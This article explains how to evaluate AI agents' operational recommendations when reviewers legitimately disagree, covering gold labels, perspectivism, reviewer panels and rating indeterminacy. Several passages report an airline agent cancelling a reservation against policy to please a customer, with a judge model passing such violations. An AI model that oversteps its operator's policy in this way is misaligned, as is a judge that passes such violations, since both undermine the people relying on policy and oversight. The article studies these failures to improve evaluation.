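# Evaluating agent recommendations when no single correct answer exists

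## What it means for a recommendation to have no single correct answer

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, calls other software to look things up and change things. Companies use agents to monitor computer systems and answer customers, and researchers are testing them on medical treatment. Much of their output is advice about what to do next. An operational recommendation is an action that an agent proposes in a live situation for someone to carry out or approve, such as undoing last night's software release, switching a patient to another drug, or refusing a refund. To evaluate the agent, someone has to decide whether its recommendations are good, which is hard when competent people disagree about the same recommendation.

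Commercial products already work this way. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers an agent that investigates outages and proposes a specific operation, along with the resource it would affect and the steps to undo it. A person must approve the operation before it runs. If a recent code change has overloaded a database, the agent may recommend a rollback, a return to the previous version of the software. In Microsoft's example of a similar agent, an alarm reports high memory use on a live service. The agent finds that memory use has climbed to 94% over two hours, that no recent release could explain it, and that a restart fixed the same symptom before. It recommends a restart and provides buttons to approve or deny it. In autonomous mode, the agent restarts the service without waiting for approval.

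A reviewer is a person who rates an agent's recommendations, and an item is one situation together with the agent's recommendation in it. Reviewers often use a rubric, a written list of criteria with a fixed scale for each. In *ARGUS*, Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) used a rubric to test an agent that diagnoses faults in Kubernetes, a common system for running software across many machines. Two reviewers scored ten of the agent's reports on whether the report named the specific fault, whether evidence backed every claim about the cause, and whether an engineer could carry out the recommended fix as written. They rated each criterion as fully met, partially met or not met. When they disagreed, a practising on-call engineer, who responds when systems fail, decided the score.

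A gold label is the single rating that evaluators treat as correct for an item. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, describes the usual way to get one, which is to ask several people and combine their answers, often by taking the majority's. Evaluators then score a system by how often it matches the gold label. Plank accepts this method for questions such as whether a picture contains a bird. The method fails for questions such as whether a comment is toxic, and Plank cites earlier work on language data that found plausible variation between people in at least 20% of cases.

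Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Position* that gold labels also carry choices that nobody sees afterwards. One of their examples is a well-known dataset that labels mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Its compiler worked from a field guide that listed the edibility of some species as unknown, and grouped those species with the poisonous ones. That was a sensible precaution, but the dataset doesn't record which mushrooms they were. A program that calls one of them edible is now marked wrong, even though nobody knew whether it was edible.

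Human reviewers are slow and expensive, and a live service has no gold labels for new requests. Many teams therefore use a judge, a language model that reads the record of an agent's actions and returns a verdict such as pass or fail.

### Three kinds of disagreement

When two careful reviewers give opposite ratings, a right answer may still exist but be hard to establish. On a chest X-ray, for example, the heart is either enlarged or not, whatever the doctors think. *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three radiologists' labels for 500 X-rays with the majority label from five others. The three matched the majority about 95% of the time when all five agreed on a finding, but 63% of the time when the five split three to two. Elangovan and colleagues also point out that if two doctors disagree about whether a disease is present,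 a coin flip will always match one of them, so a useless system can look as good as an expert. Collecting only one label per X-ray hides this uncertainty. Still, more opinions or a later test could in principle settle the matter, so a gold label is a reasonable goal.

The cause of an outage also has a single correct answer. Senja and colleagues knew the right diagnosis in all ten of their cases because they had broken the test system themselves, and the agent named the correct cause every time. When they showed the agent's reports to six on-call engineers, all six relied on the diagnosis but questioned the recommended fixes. One said, "If it did not include recommended fixes, I would fully trust it." Part of that distrust arose because a few of the fixes were vague or wrong, but even a perfect diagnosis often leaves more than one sensible thing to do.

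If a disk is nearly full, an engineer can add storage or delete old files, and either may be fine. *An N-Plus-1 GPT Agency for Critical Solution of Mechanical Engineering Analysis Problems* (2025) describes a system that has a language model solve the same problem several times and then compares the solutions. It concludes that when several solutions are correct, the correct recommendation is "arguably a set, not a singleton". The options in such a set need not be equally good. In *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation* (2025), one patient with several conditions had three sets of treatment options, and the experts' reference marked the one that replaced the patient's aspirin as preferred. A gold label that recorded only the preferred plan would count the other two as failures, the same as a dangerous prescription.

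For cases like these, Plank takes up an older suggestion that "acceptability" may be more useful than right and wrong. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) goes further for agents that present several options at once, and proposes checking how much of the set of valid options the agent covers.

Reviewers can also agree on every fact and on what each action would do, but still want different things. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) describes how the code-hosting site had to choose between goals during an outage. Maintenance work cut a network link for 43 seconds. In that time, an automatic system moved the job of recording new data from the East Coast to the West Coast, and each coast ended up with data that the other lacked. By the time engineers understood this, the West Coast databases had taken in nearly 40 minutes of users' work. The engineers decided to protect that data, restore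 the East Coast from backups and accept a much longer disruption, which lasted 24 hours and 11 minutes. GitHub said this strategy put "data integrity over site usability and time to recovery".

If an agent had recommended the quicker but riskier course, a reviewer who cared most about getting millions of programmers back to work might have approved it. A reviewer who cared most about the programmers' data would have rejected it, and the two could not have settled their disagreement by checking the log files.

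Experts within one profession can differ in the same way. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) found that experts who judged business proposals applied "different but still reasonable standards", because they weighed technical plausibility, novelty and the market differently. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), on psychiatrists who rated mental-health AI, warns that forcing consensus can push experts to abandon clinically defensible positions. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) announced a military research programme on decisions where trusted people disagree and no right answer exists.

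Different kinds of disagreement call for different remedies. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) pairs uncertainty about a fact with inquiry, competing proposals with deliberation, and conflicting interests with negotiation. It adds that people may legitimately rank values differently, and that merging their positions into one recommendation can hide whose priorities took precedence.

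Reviewers can also disagree because of a mistake or unclear instructions. A tired reviewer may misread a line, or two reviewers may interpret an ambiguous instruction differently. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes these cases, recommending feedback or retraining for a reviewer who did not follow the instructions and rewriting for instructions that are unclear. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task and the people, and notes that these interact, so a badly framed task can itself produce inconsistent ratings. Retraining can correct a misreading, but when a reviewer ranks the goals differently, it only replaces that person's ranking with someone else's.

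### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent ratings of the same items agree, while validity is how well a rating measures what it is meant to measure. A kitchen scale that always reads 500 grams too high gives perfectly reliable readings that are all wrong. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes random error as damaging reliability and systematic error as damaging validity.

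The two raters in the Kubernetes study gave the same score in 25 of 30 cases, but the on-call engineer who settled their differences also lowered four scores where both had agreed that the report fully met the criterion. In one of these cases, the recommended command searched Amazon's image registry for a software image stored on a different service. Both raters had missed the error, so comparing their scores could not reveal it.

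Judges can show the same gap on a larger scale. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations on tau2-bench, a test set in which agents handle airline and retail requests under a written policy. The test set scores each conversation by comparing the final database with the one a correct agent would have left. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when asked twice about the same conversation, but it agreed with the database scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. That disagreement alone doesn't prove the judge wrong, since the two methods look at different things. Stronger evidence is that the judge passed at least ten of 11 conversations in which human annotators confirmed that the agent had made a change the policy forbade.

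In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then edited the claims. The judges kept their verdict about 94% of the time when an edit left the right verdict unchanged, but they detected only 32% of the small edits that changed the right verdict. As Chen and colleagues note, a judge can be consistent without being accurate.

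Validity is harder to establish when no single answer exists, because it depends on what the rating is for. An on-call engineer's rating may be a good measure of whether an action will restore the service quickly but a poor measure of how it will affect customers. Two groups of reviewers can each rate consistently and measure something real, yet disagree on the same items every time, so low agreement between them does not by itself show that either group rates carelessly.

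### Correctness and fit with the requester's intent

The requester is the person the agent acts for and whose intent it should serve. A recommendation can suit the requester and still be incorrect. In one of Im's conversations, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy does not allow it to cancel. The agent should refuse, but it cancels the reservation. The customer gets what they asked for, the conversation ends politely, and the judge passes it.

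Mirsky and colleagues imagine an assistant that organises someone's busy week. It can produce a timetable with no clashes and still get the week wrong, because this person may accept moving a routine appointment but not cancelling an important meeting. The request states only some of what the person wants, so the assistant has to infer the rest from past behaviour, and priorities change. *Agentic Path Maps* argues that correctness here can be particular to the individual user, who may not know their own preferences or may revise them when asked. An outside reviewer can check the timetable for clashes but can only guess whether it suits the person without knowing what that person wanted.

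### The incident example

A fictional set of ratings illustrates these distinctions. An online shop uses an agent that recommends actions during incidents, and four reviewers each accept (1) or reject (0) ten of its recommendations. Reviewers A and B are on-call engineers who prioritize restoring service. Reviewers C and D lead customer operations and prioritize avoiding disruption to customers.

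| Item | The agent's recommendation | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restart a service that has run out of memory | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Add storage to a database whose disk is nearly full | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Renew an expired security certificate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Switch off a faulty new feature | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Restart a healthy database that has no part in the fault | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
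| 6 | Delete the error logs before anyone has read them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | Roll back the checkout software at once; customers lose unsaved orders | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | Roll back the payment software at once; customers lose unsaved orders | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | Leave a slow checkout running and wait while the team adds capacity | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | Send traffic from a failing data centre to the spare one | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

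On items 7 to 9, all four reviewers understand what would happen but disagree about which harm is worse. On item 10, reviewer B read the recommendation backwards, as sending traffic into the failing data centre, and would otherwise have accepted it. The scores don't distinguish a misreading from a disagreement, since B gave a 0 on both item 9 and item 10. The scores on item 7 would also look the same if the reviewers had disagreed about a question of fact, such as how many orders the rollback would lose. The four 1s on item 2 don't show whether adding storage was the only acceptable action, because all four reviewers might have accepted deleting old files just as readily.

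Suppose the shop now wants one gold label for each item. Items 1 to 6 are easy, and on item 10 the majority outvotes B's mistake. On items 7 to 9 the panel splits two against two. If an engineer writes those labels, the agent was right to recommend the rollbacks and wrong to recommend waiting. If a customer-operations lead writes them, all three marks flip for the same recommendations. A fifth reviewer would create a majority, but probably the one that reviewer's department favours. Elangovan and colleagues advise treating an adjudicator's label as one more expert's opinion for much the same reason. Whichever way the labels fall, at least one recommendation that half the panel would defend gets the same failing mark as item 5, which nobody would defend. The shop could drop the three items from the test, as some annotation projects do with low-agreement cases, but it would then learn nothing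 about how the agent trades speed against customers' orders.

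## Deciding whose judgement counts and whether to hold reviewers to one standard

Before the shop in the incident example collects any ratings, it has to decide whether reviewers should apply a policy it has written or give their own view of each recommendation. A reviewer who departs from the policy has made an error, whereas differences between reviewers' own views are part of what the shop wants to learn. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first approach prescriptive and the second descriptive. The paper is about annotators, who label text and images for training and testing AI systems, but an evaluator of agents faces the same choice.

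Röttger and colleagues randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The prescriptive group decided whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but had only a short definition. Kappa, in the table below, measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance.

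| Group | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The annotators given the short definition agreed with each other no more than those who gave their personal views, and there was no systematic difference in which posts each group disagreed on. So if the shop asks whether a recommendation was "correct" and defines that word in one line, it will probably get personal opinions without knowing it. Röttger and colleagues call this an undesirable middle ground, because the labels are neither a usable record of different beliefs nor a consistent application of one.

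### What speaks for each approach

Often the organisation has already decided which standard applies. If an airline's agent cancels a reservation against policy, it has made a mistake, even if a reviewer would have allowed the cancellation. The reviewer's opinion may be a good reason to change the policy, but it is little help in judging how well the agent followed it. A policy also makes disagreement between reviewers easier to act on. Röttger and colleagues describe such disagreement as "a call to action", since either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines need work. People outside the panel can also read a written policy and object to it.

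A policy that holds reviewers to one standard is hard to write. Röttger and colleagues mention that Facebook's moderators worked from 300 pages of guidelines, and even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. An agent that responds to outages will meet combinations of faults that nobody planned for, and reviewers then have to use their own judgement. Someone also has to decide whose priorities go into the policy.

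People may not apply a policy literally, even when it is clear. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people compared outfits with either a description or a dress code based on that description. They were less likely to say that an outfit broke the code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that people consider the consequences of their judgement, such as a penalty for the wearer. Reviewers might likewise hesitate to say that an agent "violated policy" but readily confirm that it did what the policy forbids.

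Personal views are more useful when the organisation has no policy or is still deciding on one, because they show which items are contested. If the shop had started with a rule against losing customers' orders, it might never have learned that its engineers would break the rule on items 7 and 8. But agreement then no longer measures how well the reviewers are doing, since two people who honestly disagree may both have done exactly what the shop asked.

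An evaluator can also combine the approaches. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of a painting of a bird, which an annotator might reasonably label "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". The shop could forbid a few things outright, such as deleting error logs before anyone has read them, and ask reviewers for their personal views on everything else. This is probably best for most operational agents, because the written rules can stay short enough for reviewers to follow.

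### How annotation researchers came to keep disagreement

Perspectivism is the view that evaluators should use the separate ratings of people who differ instead of merging them into one label. Aroyo and Welty (2015) made an influential early argument for it in *Truth Is a Lie*. They asked people how two medical terms in a sentence were related. For one sentence linking gadolinium agents to the disease nephrogenic systemic fibrosis, some annotators chose "cause" and others chose "side effect", and most experts couldn't tell which the sentence expressed. Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement carries information. A sentence that divides annotators is often vague, so a system should lose less credit for getting it wrong.

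Aroyo and Welty also distrusted detailed guidelines. Under one set, which took more than a year to write, annotators had to treat geographical relations as static, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming somewhere "to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" counted as placing her in the capital. Aroyo and Welty call this "perfuming" the agreement scores, because people have to choose answers that they may not believe. By their reasoning, the kappa of 0.78 in the hate-speech experiment shows that detailed guidelines can get 20 people to apply one standard, but that standard could be a bad one.

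Aroyo and Welty went further and claimed that outside mathematics, truth is "entirely relative". That is hard to accept for a question such as what caused an outage. Valette (2024), in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, objects that perspectivism "mistakes sincerity for truth". An annotator's label may faithfully report a reaction to a text without establishing anything about the text. Valette also points out that only one of the seven "myths" about annotation that Aroyo and Welty attack concerns truth. The other six concern method, such as the belief that one annotator per example is enough. An evaluator can reject those six and still hold that there is a fact about what caused an outage.

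*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes weak from strong perspectivism. In the weak version, evaluators collect several people's opinions and then settle on one label, by a vote or a meeting in which everyone can speak. In the strong version, they keep all the labels and use them to train or test a system. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) defines even weak perspectivism as preserving the separate labels.

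Basile and colleagues argue that supposedly objective fields need perspectivism too, and cite a study of ovarian cancer slides in which agreement between graders had a kappa of only 0.25. That figure alone doesn't show that several grades can be right, since the slides may be hard to read. Basile and colleagues list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem.

Plank introduced the term "human label variation" to address part of this confusion. "Disagreement" suggests that at most one side can be right, and Plank wanted a name for differences in which each label is plausible. The term excludes slips of attention, so in the incident example it covers the split over items 7 to 9 but not reviewer B's misreading of item 10. Plank also noticed that most papers with new methods for learning from variation still tested them against gold labels. Fleisig and colleagues explain that this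 happened because a system usually produces one output and the field had few other ways to judge it.

*Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, describes a move from estimating one hidden true label for each item to predicting each annotator's label and, more recently, the whole spread of labels. In *Perspectives in Play*, Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on such spreads reproduced them better than models trained on majority labels in all four tasks tested. But *Beyond Consensus* reports that most fairness tests in this research measure gaps between groups without a standard for what outcome would be fair. The shop could correctly predict that engineers will approve a rollback and customer-operations leads will reject it, and still not know whose view should count.

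### Objections to perspectivism

A reviewer who skims the log files can pass off a careless judgement as a difference in perspective. *Beyond Consensus* cites research in which annotators were inconsistent about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Valette adds that much annotation is tedious, repetitive and badly paid, so poor working conditions may explain some of the variation.

Perspectivists have proposed several checks on annotator quality. Fleisig and colleagues suggest including control items on which nobody could reasonably disagree, and testing whether people repeat their own ratings. Aroyo and Welty flag an annotator as low quality only if that person regularly disagrees with the crowd and doesn't generally agree with any other individual. They first remove the least clear sentences, so that nobody is penalised for receiving a bad batch. They report that their measures were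 more than 90% effective in identifying low-quality workers. The rule protects a minority of two or more who agree with each other, but not a lone dissenter, who on a small panel may be the only person with the relevant knowledge.

None of these checks would have caught B's mistake. B rated the obvious failures, items 5 and 6, correctly and agreed with A on nine items out of ten. If B had misread item 10 the same way twice, repeating it would have shown consistent ratings. Creangă and Dinu (2024), in *Designing NLP Systems That Adapt to Diverse Worldviews*, propose asking annotators to justify each label and then reconsider it in light of their explanation. They haven't tested this step, but it suits B's case because writing a sentence about sending traffic into the failing data centre would have exposed the error.

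Some views don't deserve equal standing even when people hold them sincerely. In *Subjective Isms?*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) argue that treating every annotator's view as valid works for sentiment but not for racism or sexism, because it gives prejudice the same status as the objection to it. They propose separating whether a statement contains a sexist stereotype, which depends on shared social norms, from how much it offends, which depends on the reader. Suppose an agent refuses refunds more often to customers with foreign-sounding names. Whether it does so is a matter of fact, and the shop doesn't need to preserve the view of a reviewer who approves of the pattern.

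Fleisig and colleagues recommend stating the limits of acceptable disagreement before collecting any labels. Limits that emerge from a majority vote are hard to find and even harder to contest. Written limits can also be unfair, but a reviewer can point to the sentence that is wrong.

Another criticism, made in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), is that perspectivist work largely reduces disagreement to a single demographic or social dimension. For *Beyond Demographics* (2025), researchers trained language models to predict how particular people would rate a text. Knowing a person's gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve the predictions, but knowing their earlier ratings did, by a relatively large margin. Fleisig and colleagues also report mixed results. On one hate-speech task, race helped to predict ratings and social media use helped a great deal, but gender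 and education did not help. They still recommend recruiting people from different backgrounds, partly because people deserve to be heard even when they often agree, and partly because groups can differ on particular items without differing in general.

In a company, a job title can become the same kind of shortcut. Priorities divide less neatly by department in real companies than in the incident example. An engineer who once spent a weekend recovering lost orders may be the strictest person on the panel about losing them. Asking reviewers about their priorities is safer than inferring them from their departments.

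The most practical objection is that an organisation still has to act. The shop must either roll back its checkout software or leave it in place, even if only half the panel approves of a rollback. Fleisig and colleagues reply that societies routinely act together without agreeing on values, and that people who prefer different outputs may both accept a third. If one person wants an answer that doesn't discriminate and another wants a short answer, a system can write one that satisfies both. On item 7, the agent might have recommended saving customers' open orders before rolling back, which all four reviewers could perhaps have accepted.

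Sometimes there is no time for that, or no such option, and someone with authority has to choose, as GitHub's engineers did when they put users' data ahead of a quick recovery. Perspectivism is little help with that choice. But the shop can roll back tonight and still keep the two rejections in its evaluation of the agent, because it can choose an action for one outage without treating the reviewers as if they agreed.

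### Choosing the panel

Since one extra reviewer could change the vote on items 7 to 9, whoever picks the panel also decides how much each department's opinion counts. Fleisig and colleagues describe panels ranging from "democratic" to "expert-driven". A task that needs medical knowledge calls for people with medical training, and setting a community's norms calls for the whole community. An operational recommendation usually needs both kinds of reviewer, because it depends on a prediction about what will work and a choice about who bears the burden.

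Requesters belong on the panel because they know what they wanted, for instance that a refund had to arrive before Friday or that a fix was only meant to be temporary. But they tend to be poor judges of anything beyond their own request. When an airline's agent broke policy for a customer, that customer would presumably have given it full marks, so an agent judged only by requesters can score well by agreeing to whatever they ask.

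Domain experts can tell whether the action would work, and they may catch errors that other reviewers miss, as the on-call engineer did in the Kubernetes study. But experts also make their own kinds of errors. In Aroyo and Welty's medical task, the experts agreed on only 30% of sentences and were about as accurate overall as the lay crowd. They were also far more likely to mark a relation that the sentence didn't express, because they already knew it was true. An engineer reviewing an agent's instructions might similarly fill in a missing step mentally and approve a recommendation that a newcomer couldn't carry out.

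A panel of experts may also overlook what matters to everyone else. Aroyo and Welty cite a study of a video archive in which only 14% of the tags that lay users searched for appeared in the professional cataloguers' vocabulary.

People affected by an action should have a say because they live with the result and may know things that the experts don't. Fleisig and colleagues treat lived experience as a form of expertise. Cercas Curry and colleagues cite research in which white annotators were far worse than Black annotators at recognising anti-Black racism, and they argue that a minority with the relevant experience should not simply be outvoted. In the shop's case, a customer could say whether losing an unsaved order means two minutes of retyping or missing out on the last concert ticket. Customers alone would make a poor panel, though, since few would know what would happen if the faulty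 payment software kept running. Consulting them also takes their time, and Fleisig and colleagues warn against burdening people who get little in return.

Finally, the panel needs someone who is accountable for the action. A director who will have to explain the lost orders or the long outage can say which risks the organisation will take, and can change the policy when the reviewers expose a gap. However, the other reviewers may start rating to please the director. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers on data annotation and found that workers in insecure jobs often complied with whoever commissioned the labels instead of giving their honest opinion, to avoid losing pay. Salaried engineers have more security, but they too may hesitate to fail an agent that their director has just bought.

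Basile and colleagues argue that keeping individual labels also preserves the views of people who feel intimidated in group debates, so it makes sense for reviewers to submit their ratings before any discussion and for the director to see them without names. The director can then decide what the shop will do, but shouldn't edit anyone's rating to match.

Not every member has to rate every item. Fleisig and colleagues suggest assigning items according to expertise, and Cercas Curry and colleagues would let annotators say when they lack the experience to judge. The engineers can decide whether restarting the healthy database on item 5 would help. Whoever publishes the results should also describe the reviewers. Basile and colleagues recommend reporting their number, profession and experience, and any payment or special instructions they received.

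The shop's panel does not fully cover these four roles. A and B are domain experts, and they are also requesters if the agent works for whoever is on call. C and D represent customers but are not customers themselves. They hear the complaints, which is valuable, but they may also want fewer of them. Nobody on the panel is responsible for both the length of an outage and the orders lost because of it.

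The gaps would be harder to see if the shop had asked only one department. The two engineers, A and B, would both accept six recommendations and disagree only on item 10, which B misread. The two customer-operations leads, C and D, would also accept six and disagree on none. Each panel would give the agent a similar score, but the two would have approved opposite actions on items 7 to 9.

Suppose the shop adds a few customers and a director responsible for both sales and reliability. After hearing them, the director writes a rule against discarding unsaved orders unless the software is charging customers incorrectly. On item 7, where the fault is in the checkout software and nobody is being overcharged, the rule forbids the rollback. The shop should then ask A and B again, because they were answering a different question before, and their ratings were not errors at the time. On item 8, the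 right rating under the rule depends on whether the payment software is taking the wrong amounts, which someone can look up. Item 9 stays open because the rule doesn't set a limit on how long customers should put up with a slow checkout, so the shop still needs its reviewers' own views.

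## Asking reviewers for their ratings

Once the shop has its panel, it has to design the form that reviewers fill in. Small changes to the form can make reviewers agree more or less. If agreement rises because the form clears up a misunderstanding, the ratings become more valid, but the form may also raise agreement by nudging everyone towards the same answer, which doesn't make the ratings more valid.

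### What reviewers see

On item 7, engineer A might assume that the rollback will lose three orders, while C, the customer-operations lead, assumes it will lose 3,000. Putting the real number on the form brings their ratings closer together and makes them more valid. If A and C still disagree, the shop has better evidence that their priorities differ.

But reviewers should see only the evidence that was available when the agent made its recommendation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the same limit to language models in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*. Their test used the records of 405 patients with a cancer of the upper throat, and gave the models only the evidence available at each decision point. If reviewers know that the payment software on item 8 recovered by itself ten minutes later, all four might agree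 to reject the rollback because of an outcome the agent couldn't have known.

The agent's own explanation is a harder case because it may draw attention to a log entry that the reviewer overlooked, or it may lead the whole panel to make the same mistake. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) used a design that could help the shop tell which is happening. Nineteen undergraduates each judged eight answers to maths problems without an explanation and eight with the model's justification, in mixed order, and nobody saw the same problem both ways. The shop could use this design with recommendations it knows are bad, such as restarting the healthy database on item 5. If more reviewers accept the restart after reading the agent's reasons, the explanation is increasing agreement while making the ratings less valid.

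### Whether reviewers know that an agent wrote the recommendation

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that users' ratings of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. Expectations can also raise or lower agreement among reviewers. A panel split between enthusiasts and sceptics will disagree more, while a panel that has seen the same sales presentation may agree more. Neither change is related to the recommendation itself, so hiding its source from reviewers usually makes their ratings more valid.

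Hiding which model produced an output is fairly easy. Singh, Yogin and colleagues did this in *MKA* (2026), which tested agents on professional tasks such as ranking a city's council buildings for rooftop solar panels. Hiding that an agent was involved at all is harder, because agents often have a recognisable style. The shop could rewrite every recommendation in one template and mix in some that its own engineers made during past incidents.

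Knowing that an agent wrote a command can also help a reviewer, who may then check details that a human colleague would rarely get wrong. That knowledge matters when the shop is deciding how closely to supervise the agent, but it shouldn't affect the reviewer's judgment of whether a particular rollback was a good idea.

### Whether reviewers answer before they talk

Reviewers often disagree more when they rate independently than when they rate after a meeting, and some of that extra disagreement comes from error. Discussing item 10 would probably correct B's misreading and make the ratings more valid. But in the same meeting, C might give way on item 7 because it is nearly lunchtime. The final scores would show the same agreement in both cases.

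The shop can tell these cases apart by asking for a second rating after the discussion, with a reason for any change. The experts in the MKA study worked independently and wrote a reason for every verdict. If B writes "I had the direction backwards", the new rating should replace the old one, but if C writes "happy to go along with the others", the shop should keep the original. C would have a good reason to change a rating if C learned during the meeting that the faulty software is charging customers twice.

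### Scores and comparisons

So far the shop has asked its reviewers to accept or reject each recommendation. It could instead ask for a score from 1 to 5, which allows finer distinctions, but a strict reviewer may give a 3 where another gives a 4. Scores can also cluster. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), language models scored responses one at a time, and many scores tied near the top of the scale. When a model scored the same response repeatedly, at least one rating in five differed from its most frequent score.

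Another option is to show reviewers two recommendations and ask which is better. This reduces the effect of differences in strictness, because a harsh reviewer and a lenient one can put the two in the same order. But a reviewer who compares restarting a healthy database with deleting unread error logs can only choose the less bad of two bad ideas. Reviewers can therefore agree strongly on which recommendation is better without showing whether any of them would accept it.

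Comparisons may also hide a rater's doubts. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) had language models check pairs of sentences in which one was supposed to be better. When the models had to pick one, they almost always chose the intended answer. When they rated each sentence separately from 1 to 5, they caught more of the questionable pairs but also wrongly flagged more good ones. The raters in both of these studies were language models, so the results only hint at how people would behave.

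### When more than one rating is reasonable

A forced choice is a rating format that requires the reviewer to pick exactly one option. A response set is all the options a reviewer considers reasonable for an item. If B thinks accepting and rejecting the rollback on item 7 are both reasonable, B's response set contains both options, but B can pick only one on the shop's form. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy, meaning that the rating criteria allow several valid interpretations, so one person may find more than one rating correct.

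An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), distinguishes two common causes. An item is ambiguous when it lacks context, such as "restart the database" when the shop has two databases. A criterion is vague when its central concept is imprecise, such as "acceptable" when nobody has defined it.

A translation matrix, F, describes how reviewers go from a response set to a single answer. It has a row for each option and a column for each response set, and each entry is the probability that a reviewer with that response set picks that option. If θ lists the share of reviewers with each response set, then Fθ gives the share who pick each option when forced to choose one.

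Suppose a large panel of reviewers rates one recommendation: 40% find only "accept" reasonable, 30% find only "reject" reasonable, and 30% find both reasonable. When reviewers in the last group have to choose, half pick "accept" and half pick "reject". Now suppose a judge is asked about the same recommendation many times. It finds the same options reasonable in the same proportions, but always picks "reject" when both seem reasonable.

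| Options found reasonable | Share | Reviewers' chance of picking "accept" | Judge's chance of picking "accept" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "accept" | 40% | 1 | 1 |
| Only "reject" | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 30% | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Share of "accept" under forced choice** | | **55%** | **40%** |

The third column of the table is the "accept" row of the reviewers' matrix. Multiplying each entry by its share and adding gives 0.40 + 0 + 0.15, or 55% "accept" and 45% "reject". The judge's result is 40% "accept" and 60% "reject". A majority vote would therefore give "accept" for the reviewers and "reject" for the judge, although their underlying views are identical.

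A second judge could match the panel's forced-choice result exactly but differ from it in ratings. Suppose this judge rates only "accept" as reasonable 55% of the time, only "reject" 45% of the time, and never both. In the panel, 70% rate "accept" as reasonable and 60% rate "reject" as reasonable. Adding the squared differences between the judge's percentages and the panel's gives an error of 0.045 for the second judge, compared with zero for the first. If the shop applied the same measure to the forced-choice results, the errors would swap, and it would choose the wrong judge.

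The shop also can't work out from the forced-choice results how many reviewers find each option reasonable. A split of 55 to 45 in favor of "accept" could come from a panel in which 45% find "accept" unreasonable. It could also come from a panel in which nobody does, because 10% find only "accept" reasonable and 90% find both options reasonable.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Even if reviewers make no careless errors and the evaluator knows F, the forced-choice results determine the response sets only when the task is fully specified, meaning that each possible response set has its own option on the form. The proof compares the columns of F. Someone who finds only "accept" reasonable always picks it, so the column for "accept" is (1, 0). Likewise, the column for "reject" is (0, 1). The column for "both" is a mixture of these, such as (0.5, 0.5), so reviewers who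 find both reasonable produce the same results as a mix of the other two groups. The evaluator has to work out three unknown shares from two observed ones, and infinitely many combinations fit.

The simplest remedy is to add a third option, "either is reasonable", and tell reviewers to choose it when they mean it. The panel's result would then be 40, 30 and 30, and no one would have to reconstruct it. When reviewers compare two recommendations, a well-defined "tie" option works the same way. The definition must be clear because a vague "maybe" would combine reviewers who find both answers defensible with reviewers who have no idea. One of the datasets in the study had a "No/Unsure" option, which combines people who are confident that a comment isn't toxic with people who can't tell.

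A form can also let reviewers tick every option they find reasonable. This works best with few options, because a five-point scale allows 31 different combinations of ticks. Guerdan and colleagues reduced such scales to two options for this reason, and they warn that ticking every reasonable option may take reviewers more effort than picking one.

Suppose the shop asks again about item 7. A finds only "accept" reasonable, D finds only "reject" reasonable, and B and C find both reasonable. The original scores still split two against two, but only A and D hold incompatible views. This added information makes the ratings more valid, provided that reviewers don't tick both options to avoid an argument. Obvious failures such as item 5 can help catch reviewers who do. The shop should still ask which option each reviewer would choose, because someone has to decide what to do during an outage.

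Response sets don't correct mistakes. The full model in the earlier version has a separate error matrix for the difference between the set someone would choose with care and the set they actually give. On item 10, B would have chosen only "accept" with care, but would have ticked only "reject" after misreading the recommendation.

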